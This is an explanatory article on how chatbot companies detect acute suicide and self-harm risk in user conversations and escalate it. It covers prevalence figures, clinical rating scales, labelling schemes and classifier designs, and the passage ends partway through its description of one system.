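# Detecting acute self-harm risk in AI chats and escalating to people or emergency services

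## What acute self-harm risk is and how often it appears in chats

Anyone thinking about suicide or self-harm can call or text 988 in the United States, or find a helpline in other countries at findahelpline.com.

People who are thinking of killing or injuring themselves sometimes say so to an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Some of them are at acute risk, meaning they show signs, such as intent, a plan or preparation, that they may seriously harm themselves within hours or days. Companies that run chatbots have begun to build systems to detect and respond to those signs. Typically, a model called a classifier scores the conversation. If the score passes a threshold, the system may change the reply, show a helpline number or pass the conversation to a human reviewer, who may alert someone the user knows. Such a system can miss a person in danger, and it can also flag someone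 who is not, which takes away some of that person's privacy and may make them less willing to speak openly next time.

Sometimes signs of acute risk appear only in the chat. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. According to her mother, neither her family nor her closest friend knew how bad things were, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg's parents did not sue, but other families have, including the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine.

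### The clinical terms

Suicidal ideation can be passive or active. Passive ideation is a wish to be dead, or not to wake up, without thoughts of killing oneself. Active ideation is thinking about killing oneself. Intent is the resolve to act on those thoughts, and a plan is some decision about how, when or where to do so. Preparation is a step towards carrying out the plan, such as writing farewell letters. An attempt is an act of self-injury with at least some intent to die. Non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI) is hurting oneself without any intent to die, often to relieve emotional pain.

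A person may have made a suicide plan years ago and have no wish to use it, while another may be determined to die tonight without having made a plan. This is one reason clinicians ask about intent and planning separately, often with a structured rating scale.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, arranges these states on a spectrum from NSSI through passive and active ideation to planning, intent, preparation and attempt. NSSI does not fit well at the mild end, because it is a distinct behaviour, as the primer itself states, and an injury can be medically serious whatever the person intended. The primer also lists past NSSI and past suicide attempts among the most reliable indicators of future risk, but most chatbots have no access to that history.

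People can move along the spectrum towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within a single conversation, Saltz and Leibowicz write. The interpersonal theory of suicide, which they cite, helps explain how this could happen so fast. It traces the desire for suicide to feeling both like a burden on others and cut off from them. A message from a friend may ease these feelings, a quarrel may intensify them, and the chatbot's own replies may do either.

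The text of a chat also reflects these changes imperfectly. Someone who begins with insomnia and mentions a plan an hour later may have become more suicidal, or may only have become more willing to talk. A user who writes "I'm fine now" may be calmer, or may want the questions to stop. A risk judgment made at the tenth message can therefore be too high or too low by the fiftieth. Clinicians have the same difficulty. Saltz and Leibowicz report a debate in the field about how far anyone should assign risk levels at all, since some people labeled "low-risk" soon act on thoughts they never expressed, while some labeled "high-risk" are no longer in acute distress and may be harmed by the institutions that then take charge of them.

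### How often the signs appear

Nearly every discussion of how common these chats are relies on figures from one company post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

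That is about one user in 670 and one message in 2,000. NPR applied the user share to 900 million weekly users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put weekly use at more than one billion people. The same share would now be about 1.5 million people, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the share has changed.

The user percentage covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message percentage also includes ideation and implicit signs. The message percentage is still smaller because its denominator includes everything else that users type. For example, if 1,000 people send 50 messages each, and ten of one person's messages are about suicide, that is 0.1% of users but 0.02% of messages. The two percentages are not interchangeable, and neither gives the share of conversations.

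The user figure excludes people who express only passive ideation, injure themselves without wanting to die, only hint at suicidal intent, or hide their state from the chatbot altogether. It is also a weekly figure, and multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly one because the same person may appear in many weeks. It counts signs in text, and the post has no data on how many of these people were in danger that week or went on to attempt suicide, or on whether ChatGPT made things better or worse for them.

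The estimates are also subject to measurement error. OpenAI calls the numbers its current best estimates, says they may change materially as its methods mature, and warns that small differences in method can change the result a lot when events are this rare. For example, if a detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those mistakes alone would amount to 0.10% of users, two thirds of the published 0.15%. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. The post gives no error range for either figure and does not describe any correction for such mistakes, so it is hard to say whether 0.15% is more likely too high or too low.

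Estimates of how many chats concern mental health show how much the definition matters. The medical reference service epocrates reported on an assessment of 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations. The share about mental health was 0.21% when an identifiable real person had to be seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mental health content was enough. The same classifier scored the same conversations both times, so the 23-fold difference came from the definition. Neither percentage can be used to check OpenAI's, because public conversations are probably a poor sample of private ones and mental health is a much wider topic than suicide. But the gap is a reason to ask whether a prevalence figure includes conversations with novelists, students and worried friends.

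OpenAI's later updates have not replaced the October 2025 estimate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new count of weekly users but no new share of users at risk. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) calls serious safety situations "rare" but gives no figure. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. The Korea Times' coverage of that report, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), gives figures for time spent but none for self-harm. OpenAI has also cautioned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

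There is even less evidence for other chatbots. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) noted that as of May 2026 Google had released no comparable share for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. To estimate how many conversations a year US users have with any chatbot in which they seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, they assumed that OpenAI's 0.15% held for every major platform and every week since January 2024, and multiplied it by estimates of US weekly users. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

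Mengesha and colleagues state most of these assumptions and give the estimate medium confidence, which seems too high for the absolute numbers. The 0.15% covers explicit planning or intent, which is narrower than seeking support, and it counts users, some of whom have several such conversations in a week. The threefold rise is more reliable, though it comes entirely from growth in the number of users, because they assume the share stays constant.

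Public incident databases, which collect news reports, cannot supply the missing data. The same researchers searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. One of the twelve was a report of OpenAI's own statement about its users.

Outside access to usage data may provide a better source. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, released a privacy-preserving dataset on how real users talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with Transluce to build it.

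### What can happen after a disclosure

Once a user says something alarming or a classifier flags it, the possible responses range from the least intrusive to the most. A system may use several at once and need not follow that order.

At the lowest level of response, the chatbot changes its reply: it acknowledges what the person feels, declines to give harmful information and steers them towards help. OpenAI has trained its models to do this since early 2023, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A company can also route the flagged conversation to a different model or set of instructions. In both cases, nobody other than the user sees the conversation.

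Crisis resources come next: helpline numbers, text lines and emergency numbers. OpenAI said in that August 2025 post that ChatGPT refers people to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and findahelpline.com elsewhere. The user still has to contact the service. A warm handoff makes this easier by connecting the user directly to a human helper, but it is still voluntary.

In human review, a trained person reads the flagged conversation and decides what happens next, so the user loses some privacy even if the reviewer closes the case at once. In August 2025, OpenAI described such review only for users who were planning to harm others. By May 2026, it had extended review to self-harm as part of an alert system.

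Some alerts go to people the user knows. Parents can receive alerts about a linked teenager's account. In May 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact, an opt-in feature that lets adults name someone the company may notify if reviewers see a serious safety concern. The notice gives the general reason without including the chat, but even that reason may be something the user has told nobody.

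The highest level of escalation is to emergency services. A welfare check is a visit by police or other responders to see whether a person is safe. Active rescue means sending emergency services, without the person's consent, to someone judged to be at imminent risk, and some crisis hotlines do this. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with lived experience that such interventions can go badly, especially for minority groups at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric ward against their will. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing users' privacy.

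A mistaken response does more harm the further it escalates. A novelist who gets an unneeded helpline number loses a few seconds, but a police visit may cause the same novelist serious harm. Calling the police may therefore require much more certainty than giving a gentler reply. However, the milder responses depend on the user to act, and a person in the worst danger may be the least able to.

### Right and wrong flags

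A flag is a classifier's decision that a message or conversation needs a further step. A flag is a true positive if the person is at risk and a false positive if they are not. An unflagged conversation is a false negative if the person is at risk and a true negative if they are not. The table shows a hypothetical classifier's results on 1,000 conversations, 100 of them with a user at acute risk.

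| | At acute risk | Not at acute risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from it:

- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the risk is present: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
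- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 855 of 900, or 95%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are true cases: 90 of 135, or about 67%.

Sensitivity matters most to the person in danger because it is the chance that the system will notice them, while reviewers care most about PPV, the share of conversations in their queue that are true cases. Engineers usually call these measures recall and precision, as OpenAI does when it says that it must tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. Lowering the threshold catches more of the ten missed people but adds to the 45 false alarms. PPV also depends on the base rate, and it falls steeply when true cases are much rarer than the 10% in the table, as they are in ordinary chat traffic.

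High scores on these measures can come from an easier task than detecting acute risk. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an article in *BMJ Mental Health*, reports 98% sensitivity and 100% specificity and PPV, measured against human review, for identifying mental health conversations in a public set of 5,000 test conversations about health. Recognising the subject of a conversation is much easier than judging whether its author is in immediate danger, and only 4.5% of the 332 conversations identified, or about 15, concerned a suicidal crisis.

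All four measures also depend on knowing who was actually at risk. If "at risk" meant "will die by suicide", almost every flag would be false. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years. The others may still have needed help when they wrote. In practice, therefore, trained readers usually judge risk from the text, and a sensitivity of 90% means that the classifier found 90% of what those readers would have flagged. The calculation leaves out people whose danger never showed in their words.

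## Defining risk levels and labelling conversations

Trained readers will flag the same conversations only if they work from the same definitions. Classifiers depend on those definitions too, because developers train or test them on the readers' labels. Teams often start from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which clinicians already use. California law now gives companion chatbot operators another reason to choose an established instrument, because it requires them to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation.

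### The Columbia scale, level by level

The *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Posner, Brent and colleagues, 2009) is an interview script for people trained to use it. The interviewer first asks whether the person has wished to be dead, then whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves. If the answer to the second question is yes, the interviewer asks three more, about method, intent and plan. The table gives an invented message for each of the five levels of ideation.

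| Level | Meaning | What a user might write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Wish to be dead | "Some mornings I wish I just wasn't here." |
| 2 | Active thoughts of suicide, with no method, intent or plan | "I've been thinking about killing myself lately." |
| 3 | Has thought of a method, but has no specific plan and no intent to act | "I've thought about how, but I'd never do it." |
| 4 | Some intent to act, but no specific plan | "I think I might really do it. I haven't worked anything out." |
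| 5 | Intent, with a plan at least partly worked out | "I've picked the day and I mean to go through with it." |

Some evidence suggests that the step from level 3 to level 4 matters. Posner, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, tested the scale in three groups, including 124 adolescents who had attempted suicide, or begun an attempt that was interrupted, in the previous 90 days. Those whose ideation had ever reached level 4 or 5 had about four times the risk of a further attempt during the study. But this was a small group at very high risk, and a third had dropped out of the assessments by week 24. The rating also covered the worst period of each person's life, not just how they felt at the time.

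The scale rates behaviour separately from thoughts. It divides behaviour into actual attempts, attempts that someone or something else interrupted, attempts that the person broke off, preparatory acts and non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI). The interviewer asks about both thoughts and behaviour over the person's lifetime, then about thoughts in the past month and behaviour in the past three months. Further questions cover how often the thoughts come, how long they last, whether the person can control them, what keeps the person from acting on them and the reasons for them.

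A chat rarely contains all the information needed to assign a risk level. If a user writes "I've been thinking about killing myself" without mentioning a plan, an interviewer would ask about one, but a person labelling the text afterwards cannot. Labelling rules therefore need a "not stated" option beside "yes" and "no", because without it someone at level 5 could be labelled level 2.

### From levels to labels

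Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, reduced the scale to four labels for written posts and tied each one to a clinical response:

- Indicator: the post mentions suicide or self-harm, but there is no clear sign that the writer is at risk. It is enough to make resources available.
- Ideation: the writer has passive suicidal thoughts or is in serious distress. This calls for direct engagement, a safety plan and follow-up.
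- Behavior: the writer has active thoughts along with signs such as a method, urgency or intent. This calls for prompt evaluation.
- Attempt: the writer describes a past or imminent attempt, says goodbye or has an immediate plan. This is a psychiatric emergency.

Tying labels to responses is sensible, because labels are meant to help someone decide what to do. But the scheme puts thoughts and behaviour on one scale, while the C-SSRS separates them by design. A person who has thought of a method but says they would never use it is at level 3 of ideation on the C-SSRS, yet gets the label Behavior here. Someone at level 2, with active thoughts and nothing more, does not clearly fit either of the middle definitions. Krishnan and colleagues put such cases under Ideation when they sorted a second set of statements, and labellers would need that rule in writing.

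*Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026) uses a good format for such rules. Each label has a card with its definition, what to include, what to exclude and which other labels people confuse it with. The cards were for a language model, but a human labeller needs the same information.

### Hard cases

The four definitions above cover worry about another person but have no rule for metaphor, fiction or coded language, so a team has to write its own. The team can avoid many disputes by having labellers record separately who is at risk, whether the words are literal, when the events happened and whether the person wanted to die.

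"This deadline is killing me" is a metaphor and needs no risk label. "I can't do this any more" could be about a job, a marriage or being alive, and earlier messages often show which. If they do not, the labeller should mark the message as unclear. A test that leaves out unclear messages cannot measure how well a system handles them. A clinician wrote 450 single sentences for Krishnan and colleagues' second test set, 45 of them deliberately undecidable, but the researchers dropped those 45 before scoring.

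When a user writes fiction, the label should describe the user's risk, not the character's. Krishnan and colleagues draw a related distinction between grading how harmful a text is and grading how much risk its author is in. A bleak chapter can raise content policy questions even when the novelist is well. But some people talk about themselves through a character. If the character has the same job and recent divorce as the user, the labeller should record possible personal risk.

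The four-level scheme's Attempt label includes past attempts, so it could apply both to "I tried to kill myself when I was nineteen" and to a goodbye message from tonight. The C-SSRS avoids this problem with its time windows. A past attempt is still worth recording, but in a separate field, with a date if the user gives one.

A message expressing worry about someone else, such as "My brother says he can't see a reason to go on", gets the lowest label, Indicator, because the scheme grades the writer's risk. But the brother may be in immediate danger, and the writer may need more than a list of helplines. A separate field recording who is at risk would distinguish these messages from harmless mentions.

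Some users refer to dying in coded language. Suppose a user has explained that "going home" is their phrase for dying, and a week later writes "I'm going home on Friday." A labeller who sees only the second message will take it for a travel plan. Groups also have private terms, and the meanings change, so a team needs an up-to-date glossary and labellers who know the community.

**Non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI).** Under the C-SSRS, self-injury with any wish to die counts as an attempt, and the interviewer may infer that wish from the circumstances even when the person denies it. "I hurt myself again last night, it calms me down" suggests NSSI but doesn't rule out a wish to die. The message doesn't clearly fit the four-level scheme. Indicator is wrong because the writer is clearly describing a personal problem, yet the writer may have no suicidal thoughts. A separate label is better, along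 with a question about whether the injury needs medical care.

### Message, conversation, sessions or account

A team also has to decide what unit to label, such as a post or a user, because a system can look accurate on one unit and fail on another. Krishnan and colleagues labelled single posts because moderation tools usually score one message at a time. They compare their collection with two older Reddit collections, in which each label applies to a user across a posting history.

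Labels on individual messages show exactly where a sign of risk appeared, which makes them easy to check. But they leave out the surrounding conversation, which a reader needs to understand a message such as "going home".

Labelling the whole conversation lets the reader see that context but loses the order of events. If a user states an intent to die in message 8 and the classifier flags the conversation at message 35, scoring by conversation counts this as a success, although the user went 27 messages without help. The team also needs a rule for conversations in which the risk level changes. If someone states a plan and later says they feel safe, the team can record the highest level, the last level or both. Recording both seems best, because the highest level suits a safety check and the last one suits the choice of the next reply.

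Reviewing several sessions together can reveal a slow decline or a recurring phrase that no single conversation would show, but the company must keep and link sensitive chats to do this. A label for a whole period also hides when the danger was greatest.

An account label is the coarsest kind of label. It can stay in place for months after a crisis has passed, and using it means assuming that only one person uses the account. Under a "highest level ever" rule, it also inflates apparent risk over time because it can never be lowered.

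### How far clinicians agree

Krishnan and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to label the same 20 Reddit posts independently, using the written rules. Each pair disagreed on two or three posts, always by a single level. Their weighted kappa was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement.

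That is very high agreement, but on very few posts. One of the three psychiatrists had written the rules, and he recruited the other two from his hospital department. He alone labelled the remaining 496 posts. One-level disagreements also lower kappa only slightly, but some of them matter a great deal, because Ideation calls for a safety plan and follow-up and Behavior calls for a prompt evaluation. Krishnan and colleagues say that 20 posts are too few to reveal a consistent difference at the boundary between those two levels.

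Clinicians agree less when they estimate a patient's overall risk. In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) describe the reliability of such estimates as "moderate at best". The comparison is loose because the two results come from different materials, but it makes sense that people agree more easily about what a text contains than about what its author will do. A team can probably get consistent labels if it asks labellers only about what the text contains.

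### What Reddit data leaves out

Private chats are hard to obtain, so researchers often use public Reddit posts. Krishnan and colleagues collected 516 posts by hand from r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people in crisis, during one week in May 2026. Li and colleagues used 1,635 posts from a competition dataset, written by only 153 people, or almost 11 posts each on average. With so few writers, a model can appear to recognise signs of risk when it has only learned those people's habits. Li and colleagues guarded against this by keeping each person's posts together when they split the data for training and testing.

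Some labels have very few examples. Krishnan and colleagues had 54 posts for Ideation, so a few different decisions would noticeably change a score for that label. The mix of labels also depends on how people built the collections. Attempt accounts for 41% of Krishnan and colleagues' posts and 7% of Li and colleagues', although both use the same four label names. Krishnan and colleagues deliberately sought out posts for underrepresented levels, and they warn against using their proportions to estimate how many alerts a real system would produce.

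Neither description of the data gives the writers' age, gender or country. A team therefore cannot check whether its labels work as well for a 15-year-old as for a 60-year-old veteran, though both belong to groups with a raised risk. The posts in Krishnan and colleagues' data are all in English.

Krishnan and colleagues also left out Reddit posts that had too little text to judge alone, while a chat message is often only a few words and depends on the reply before it. Every post in their collection came from a crisis forum. Ranking those posts well shows that a system can distinguish severe distress from milder distress, but not that it can find a rare disclosure among everyday requests, such as those for recipes or code. Krishnan and colleagues state that nobody has tested whether their results apply to chatbot conversations.

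### Stated risk and future acts

Even perfect labels would describe only what people wrote. Krishnan and colleagues did not know what later happened to the writers, and they state that their labels do not measure suicide risk. Predicting whether someone will act is a separate task, and decades of research have made little progress on it.

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research that had followed people over time. The studies gave 3,428 estimates of how well some factor predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved over the 50 years. The studies rarely tested several factors together and lasted almost ten years on average, so the result is weaker evidence about combined factors or about risk in the next few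 hours. Franklin and colleagues recommended moving to machine learning.

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed models that combine many factors and simulated their use across whole populations. Seventeen articles met the review's criteria, according to HCPLive's *Suicide prediction models show significant innaccuracy*. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, a later review protocol, reports that most of the models had a PPV of 0.01 or lower for death by suicide, meaning that at most one in 100 of the people each flagged died by suicide in the period it covered.

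Researchers disagree about whether that makes the models useless. *Suicide prediction models* (2020), a review of the tools and the criticisms of them, called the existing tools "suboptimal" and left open whether they could be improved. Defenders can point to the health-record model in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, where the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths. Among patients in that top group, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. Those rates may well justify phoning everyone in the group, but they fall far short of justifying forced treatment.

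Clinicians do not predict suicide attempts much better. *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of 1,818 patients, found that clinicians' assessments alone had an AUC of 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 within six. AUC is the probability that a person who went on to attempt suicide had received a higher score than one who did not, so random guessing gives 0.50. A June 2026 review by Teismann and colleagues concluded that neither clinical judgment nor artificial intelligence predicts suicidal behaviour well enough to guide decisions about an individual.

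Most of this research concerns diagnoses, histories and ratings over months or years. A statement such as "I'm going to do it tonight" is a different kind of evidence, and it would be reckless to ignore it just because risk factors predict poorly. But we can't assume that most attempts follow such a statement. Teismann and colleagues cite surveys in which 11% to 17% of respondents said they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan before their attempt.

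### What "imminent" can mean

A short time window makes prediction harder because fewer people die by suicide in a day than in a year. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who had just left psychiatric hospital, a group at very high risk, assuming a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. For each correct prediction of suicide, there were about 77 false positives over one year, 660 over one week and 4,600 over one day. The one-day figure is a rough illustration, because the model counts only deaths and its accuracy figures come from studies with much longer follow-up. Even so, the result is enough to show that an "imminent" risk label does not mean the person will probably die today.

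A risk label can record a fact that a reader can verify, such as "the user states an intent to act within 24 hours" or "the user describes an attempt in progress". The labeller should attach the words that support the label and note when the user wrote them. A reviewer who opens the first case two days later can then see that the 24 hours have passed and that someone needs to check how the user is now.

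This approach still gives a reason to act, even though it does not claim to predict suicide. Teismann and colleagues compare it to treating chest pain, where doctors respond to the severity of symptoms without first working out who will die. They also warn that severity alone is a weak basis for drastic steps such as involuntary hospitalisation, so an "imminent" label should not trigger such a step by itself.

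A conversation without signs of danger should be labelled "none stated" rather than "low risk", because Teismann and colleagues report that roughly 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell anyone. In its self-harm guideline, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence also tells clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment.

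## Building a detector that reads the whole conversation

A chatbot company needs software to assign risk labels because no team of readers could keep up with the number of messages. The designs range from word lists to language models that read everything the user has written so far. The more complex designs are better at recognising indirect statements, but they cost more to run and can make mistakes that a word list would not.

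### Keyword rules

A keyword detector searches each message for words and phrases on a list. It is fast, cheap to run and easy to inspect, but the list soon needs exceptions. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) describes a system named Anian that has seven categories of rule. Direct statements about suicide always trigger escalation, and phrases such as "life has no meaning" count as moderate risk. Three of the categories exist only to prevent false alarms from negation ("no suicidal thoughts"), quotations and reports about other people, and idioms that contain alarming words.

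These exceptions also cause the detector to miss real risk. A negation rule could cancel the alarm for "I'm not suicidal, I just don't plan to be here next month." A rule that discounts other people's risk would ignore a user who says their brother can't see a reason to go on.

People in danger also avoid the listed words. For *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected Chinese chats from 20 public Telegram groups about suicide and built a list of 3,508 warning terms, including slang, abbreviations and words that sound like the intended one. They studied 442 of the terms, 52 explicit and 390 implicit. Of the high-risk stretches of chat, 37.6% contained only implicit terms, so a detector that used just the 52 explicit terms would miss them all. A longer explicit list might do better. The researchers found these chats by searching for terms on their own list, so the data also leaves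 out anyone who used none of them.

### A score for each message

Many developers send each message to a moderation API, an online service that returns scores for categories of harmful content. OpenAI's service has separate scores for self-harm, intent to self-harm and self-harm instructions. Vendors built these services to find content that breaks their policies. A high self-harm score means the text is probably about self-harm, but it is a poor guide to how much danger the author is in.

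Krishnan and colleagues found that OpenAI's scores were a poor guide to the labels on their 516 Reddit posts. They divided the scores into four bands, one for each label, and compared the result with classifiers trained on the posts and with language models given a clinical prompt. A psychiatrist wrote the prompt, which defined each label and the distinctions a clinician would draw, such as between passive and active ideation.

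The table shows some of the results. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV into one number, with 1 as a perfect score. High-risk F1 measures how well a method separates the two severe labels, Behavior and Attempt, from the two milder ones. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all four labels, weighting each equally.

| Method | High-risk F1 | Macro F1 | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI moderation scores, best version | 0.860 | 0.395 | 0.604 |
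| MentalBERT with a classifier trained on the posts | 0.818 | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, clinical prompt | 0.855 | 0.498 | 0.684 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, clinical prompt | 0.836 | 0.562 | 0.696 |

The moderation scores had the highest high-risk F1 of any method, but a rule that called every post high-risk would already score 0.787, because 335 of the 516 posts carried one of the two severe labels. The moderation scores were much worse at telling the four levels apart. They put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts under Attempt, the label for a psychiatric emergency. If a company sent every post rated Attempt to human reviewers, the most urgent cases would be hard to find in the queue.

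Krishnan and colleagues credit the improvement to clinical framing, meaning the definitions in the prompt. They acknowledge that their experiment can't establish this, because it changed the instructions and the underlying system at the same time. They did not test the same language models with a prompt that named the scale but defined nothing. The psychiatrist who created the rules and labels also wrote the prompt, so part of the advantage may be agreement with one clinician, although he wrote the prompt before he labelled anything. The prompt's exact wording seems to matter little, since three versions gave macro F1 scores within about 0.02 of each other on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

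Even with the clinical prompt, no model recognised Ideation well, with F1 scores from 0.154 to 0.324 across all methods. A detector of this kind may help find severe statements, but it cannot yet reliably tell passive suicidal thoughts from general distress.

Requiring Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain its judgment before giving a label lowered its macro F1 from 0.562 to 0.435 on the Reddit posts, but raised its accuracy from 0.721 to 0.765 on 405 short sentences written by a clinician. The moderation scores reached a high-risk F1 of only 0.40 to 0.43 on those sentences because many milder statements also scored as severe. Chat messages are closer in length to the sentences than to the posts, but real users write less clearly than a clinician writing test items.

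Labelling posts with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about $1.05 per 1,000 posts and took 0.56 seconds per post. At that price, a service with a billion messages a day would pay about $1 million daily, and more if the detector also read earlier turns.

### Reading earlier turns

A conversation-level classifier uses the latest message and the transcript so far to score the user's current risk. The table shows six messages from an invented user and the results one might expect from each kind of detector.

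| Turn | The user's message | Message-level detector | Conversation-level detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Help me write to my landlord. I want to end the lease this month." | No flag | No flag |
| 2 | "This form is killing me. Why two signatures?" | No flag, though a keyword rule might raise one | No flag |
| 3 | "Everyone will have it easier once I'm out of the way." | Higher score, still below the threshold | Higher score, but this could be about moving out |
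| 4 | "Who would take an old dog for good?" | No flag | **Flag:** feels like a burden, is ending a lease and giving up a pet |
| 5 | "No, I'm not moving. I just won't be around." | Higher score, still below the threshold | **Flag:** moving house no longer explains it |
| 6 | "I'm going to kill myself on Friday." | **Flag** | **Flag:** states intent and a day |

The conversation-level detector flags the user two turns earlier, at turn 4. The evidence is still weak then, because people who move house also end leases and find new homes for dogs. It is enough for the chatbot to ask a direct question, but probably not enough to alert anyone. If the user had written at turn 5 that the new flat doesn't allow pets, the flag would have been a false alarm that the message-level detector would not have raised.

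Measured gains from context are smaller than this example suggests. Wang and colleagues tested language models on whole stretches of chat, then on the suspicious message alone. Removing the context lowered macro F1 for 18 of the 21 models in their main results and raised it for three. The median loss was about three points out of 100, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that context is essential. The test probably understates the benefit of context because every suspicious message contained a warning term, unlike the question about the dog. But the stretches of chat also included messages sent after the suspicious one, which a live detector would not have.

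The detector should also read the chatbot's replies. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for psychological risk factors in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations, and found that a factor present in one reply tended to recur in the next. A single detection is weak evidence of harm, but several in a row may show that the chatbot is making things worse, which a detector that reads only the user's messages would miss.

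A detector that rereads the whole conversation after every message needs much more computation as the conversation grows. Over 50 messages, it reads 1,275 messages in all, compared with 50 for a detector that reads each message once. Developers can reduce this work by reusing earlier computation, reading only the most recent messages, or keeping a running summary. But a summary or a short window may leave out an earlier line that the detector needs to understand a later message.

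Good results on synthetic conversations may also fail to carry over to real ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared general-purpose guard models, which screen conversations for many kinds of harm. The models were almost perfect on synthetic test conversations. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard still had an AUC of 0.997, but Llama Guard 3's fell to 0.695.

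### A fast filter and a slower verifier

A two-stage system saves compute by running a fast, high-sensitivity filter on all the traffic and passing only suspicious cases to a slower language model. This second model, the verifier, dismisses the false alarms.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve a user at risk. The filter catches 95 of them and wrongly passes on 5% of the rest, so the verifier receives 5,090 conversations instead of 100,000. If the verifier confirms 95% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones, about 90 true cases and 500 false alarms remain.

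The verifier has removed nearly 4,500 false alarms, but it has also wrongly cleared about five people the filter had flagged. It cannot catch the five people the filter missed, because it never receives their conversations. Developers therefore set the filter to flag too many conversations and rely on the verifier to remove the false alarms.

They also have to decide what the verifier does when it is unsure. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in a related system that checks single chatbot replies. A language model answers factual questions about the user's message and the reply, and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict. If the model cannot tell whether there are signs of a crisis, the system assumes that there are. Its rate of false crisis alarms was 48.1%, compared with 28.4% when the same model judged the exchange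 directly.

The cautious default also turned technical errors into alarms. After the team revised the rules and the prompt, the share of replies the system blocked on 500 borderline health questions rose from 6% to 16%. Much of the increase came from 56 cases in which the model's answers fell outside the permitted options, which triggered the default. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence on whether the default catches crises that a less cautious one would miss. Two clinicians on the team reviewed its measured drawbacks and decided to keep the default.

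The LLM judge had a different fault. It marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as needing one, yet when the same model was prompted only to check whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55. This suggests that a verifier should be given narrow questions where possible, and that plain text matching is better for checking something like a helpline number.

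### Ash

Ash is a chatbot for mental health support made by the company Slingshot AI. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, describe two systems that run side by side. The chat model itself has training in recognising risk and offering crisis resources. A separate classifier monitors the user's text without access to the chat model's replies or internal state. It works in four steps:

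1. A filter converts the user's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The filter can therefore recognise a statement that shares no words with its training examples. Slingshot AI trained it on real usage data and set it for high sensitivity.
2. A slower language model checks each flagged message and dismisses false alarms.
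3. If the verifier confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and direct routes to human support.
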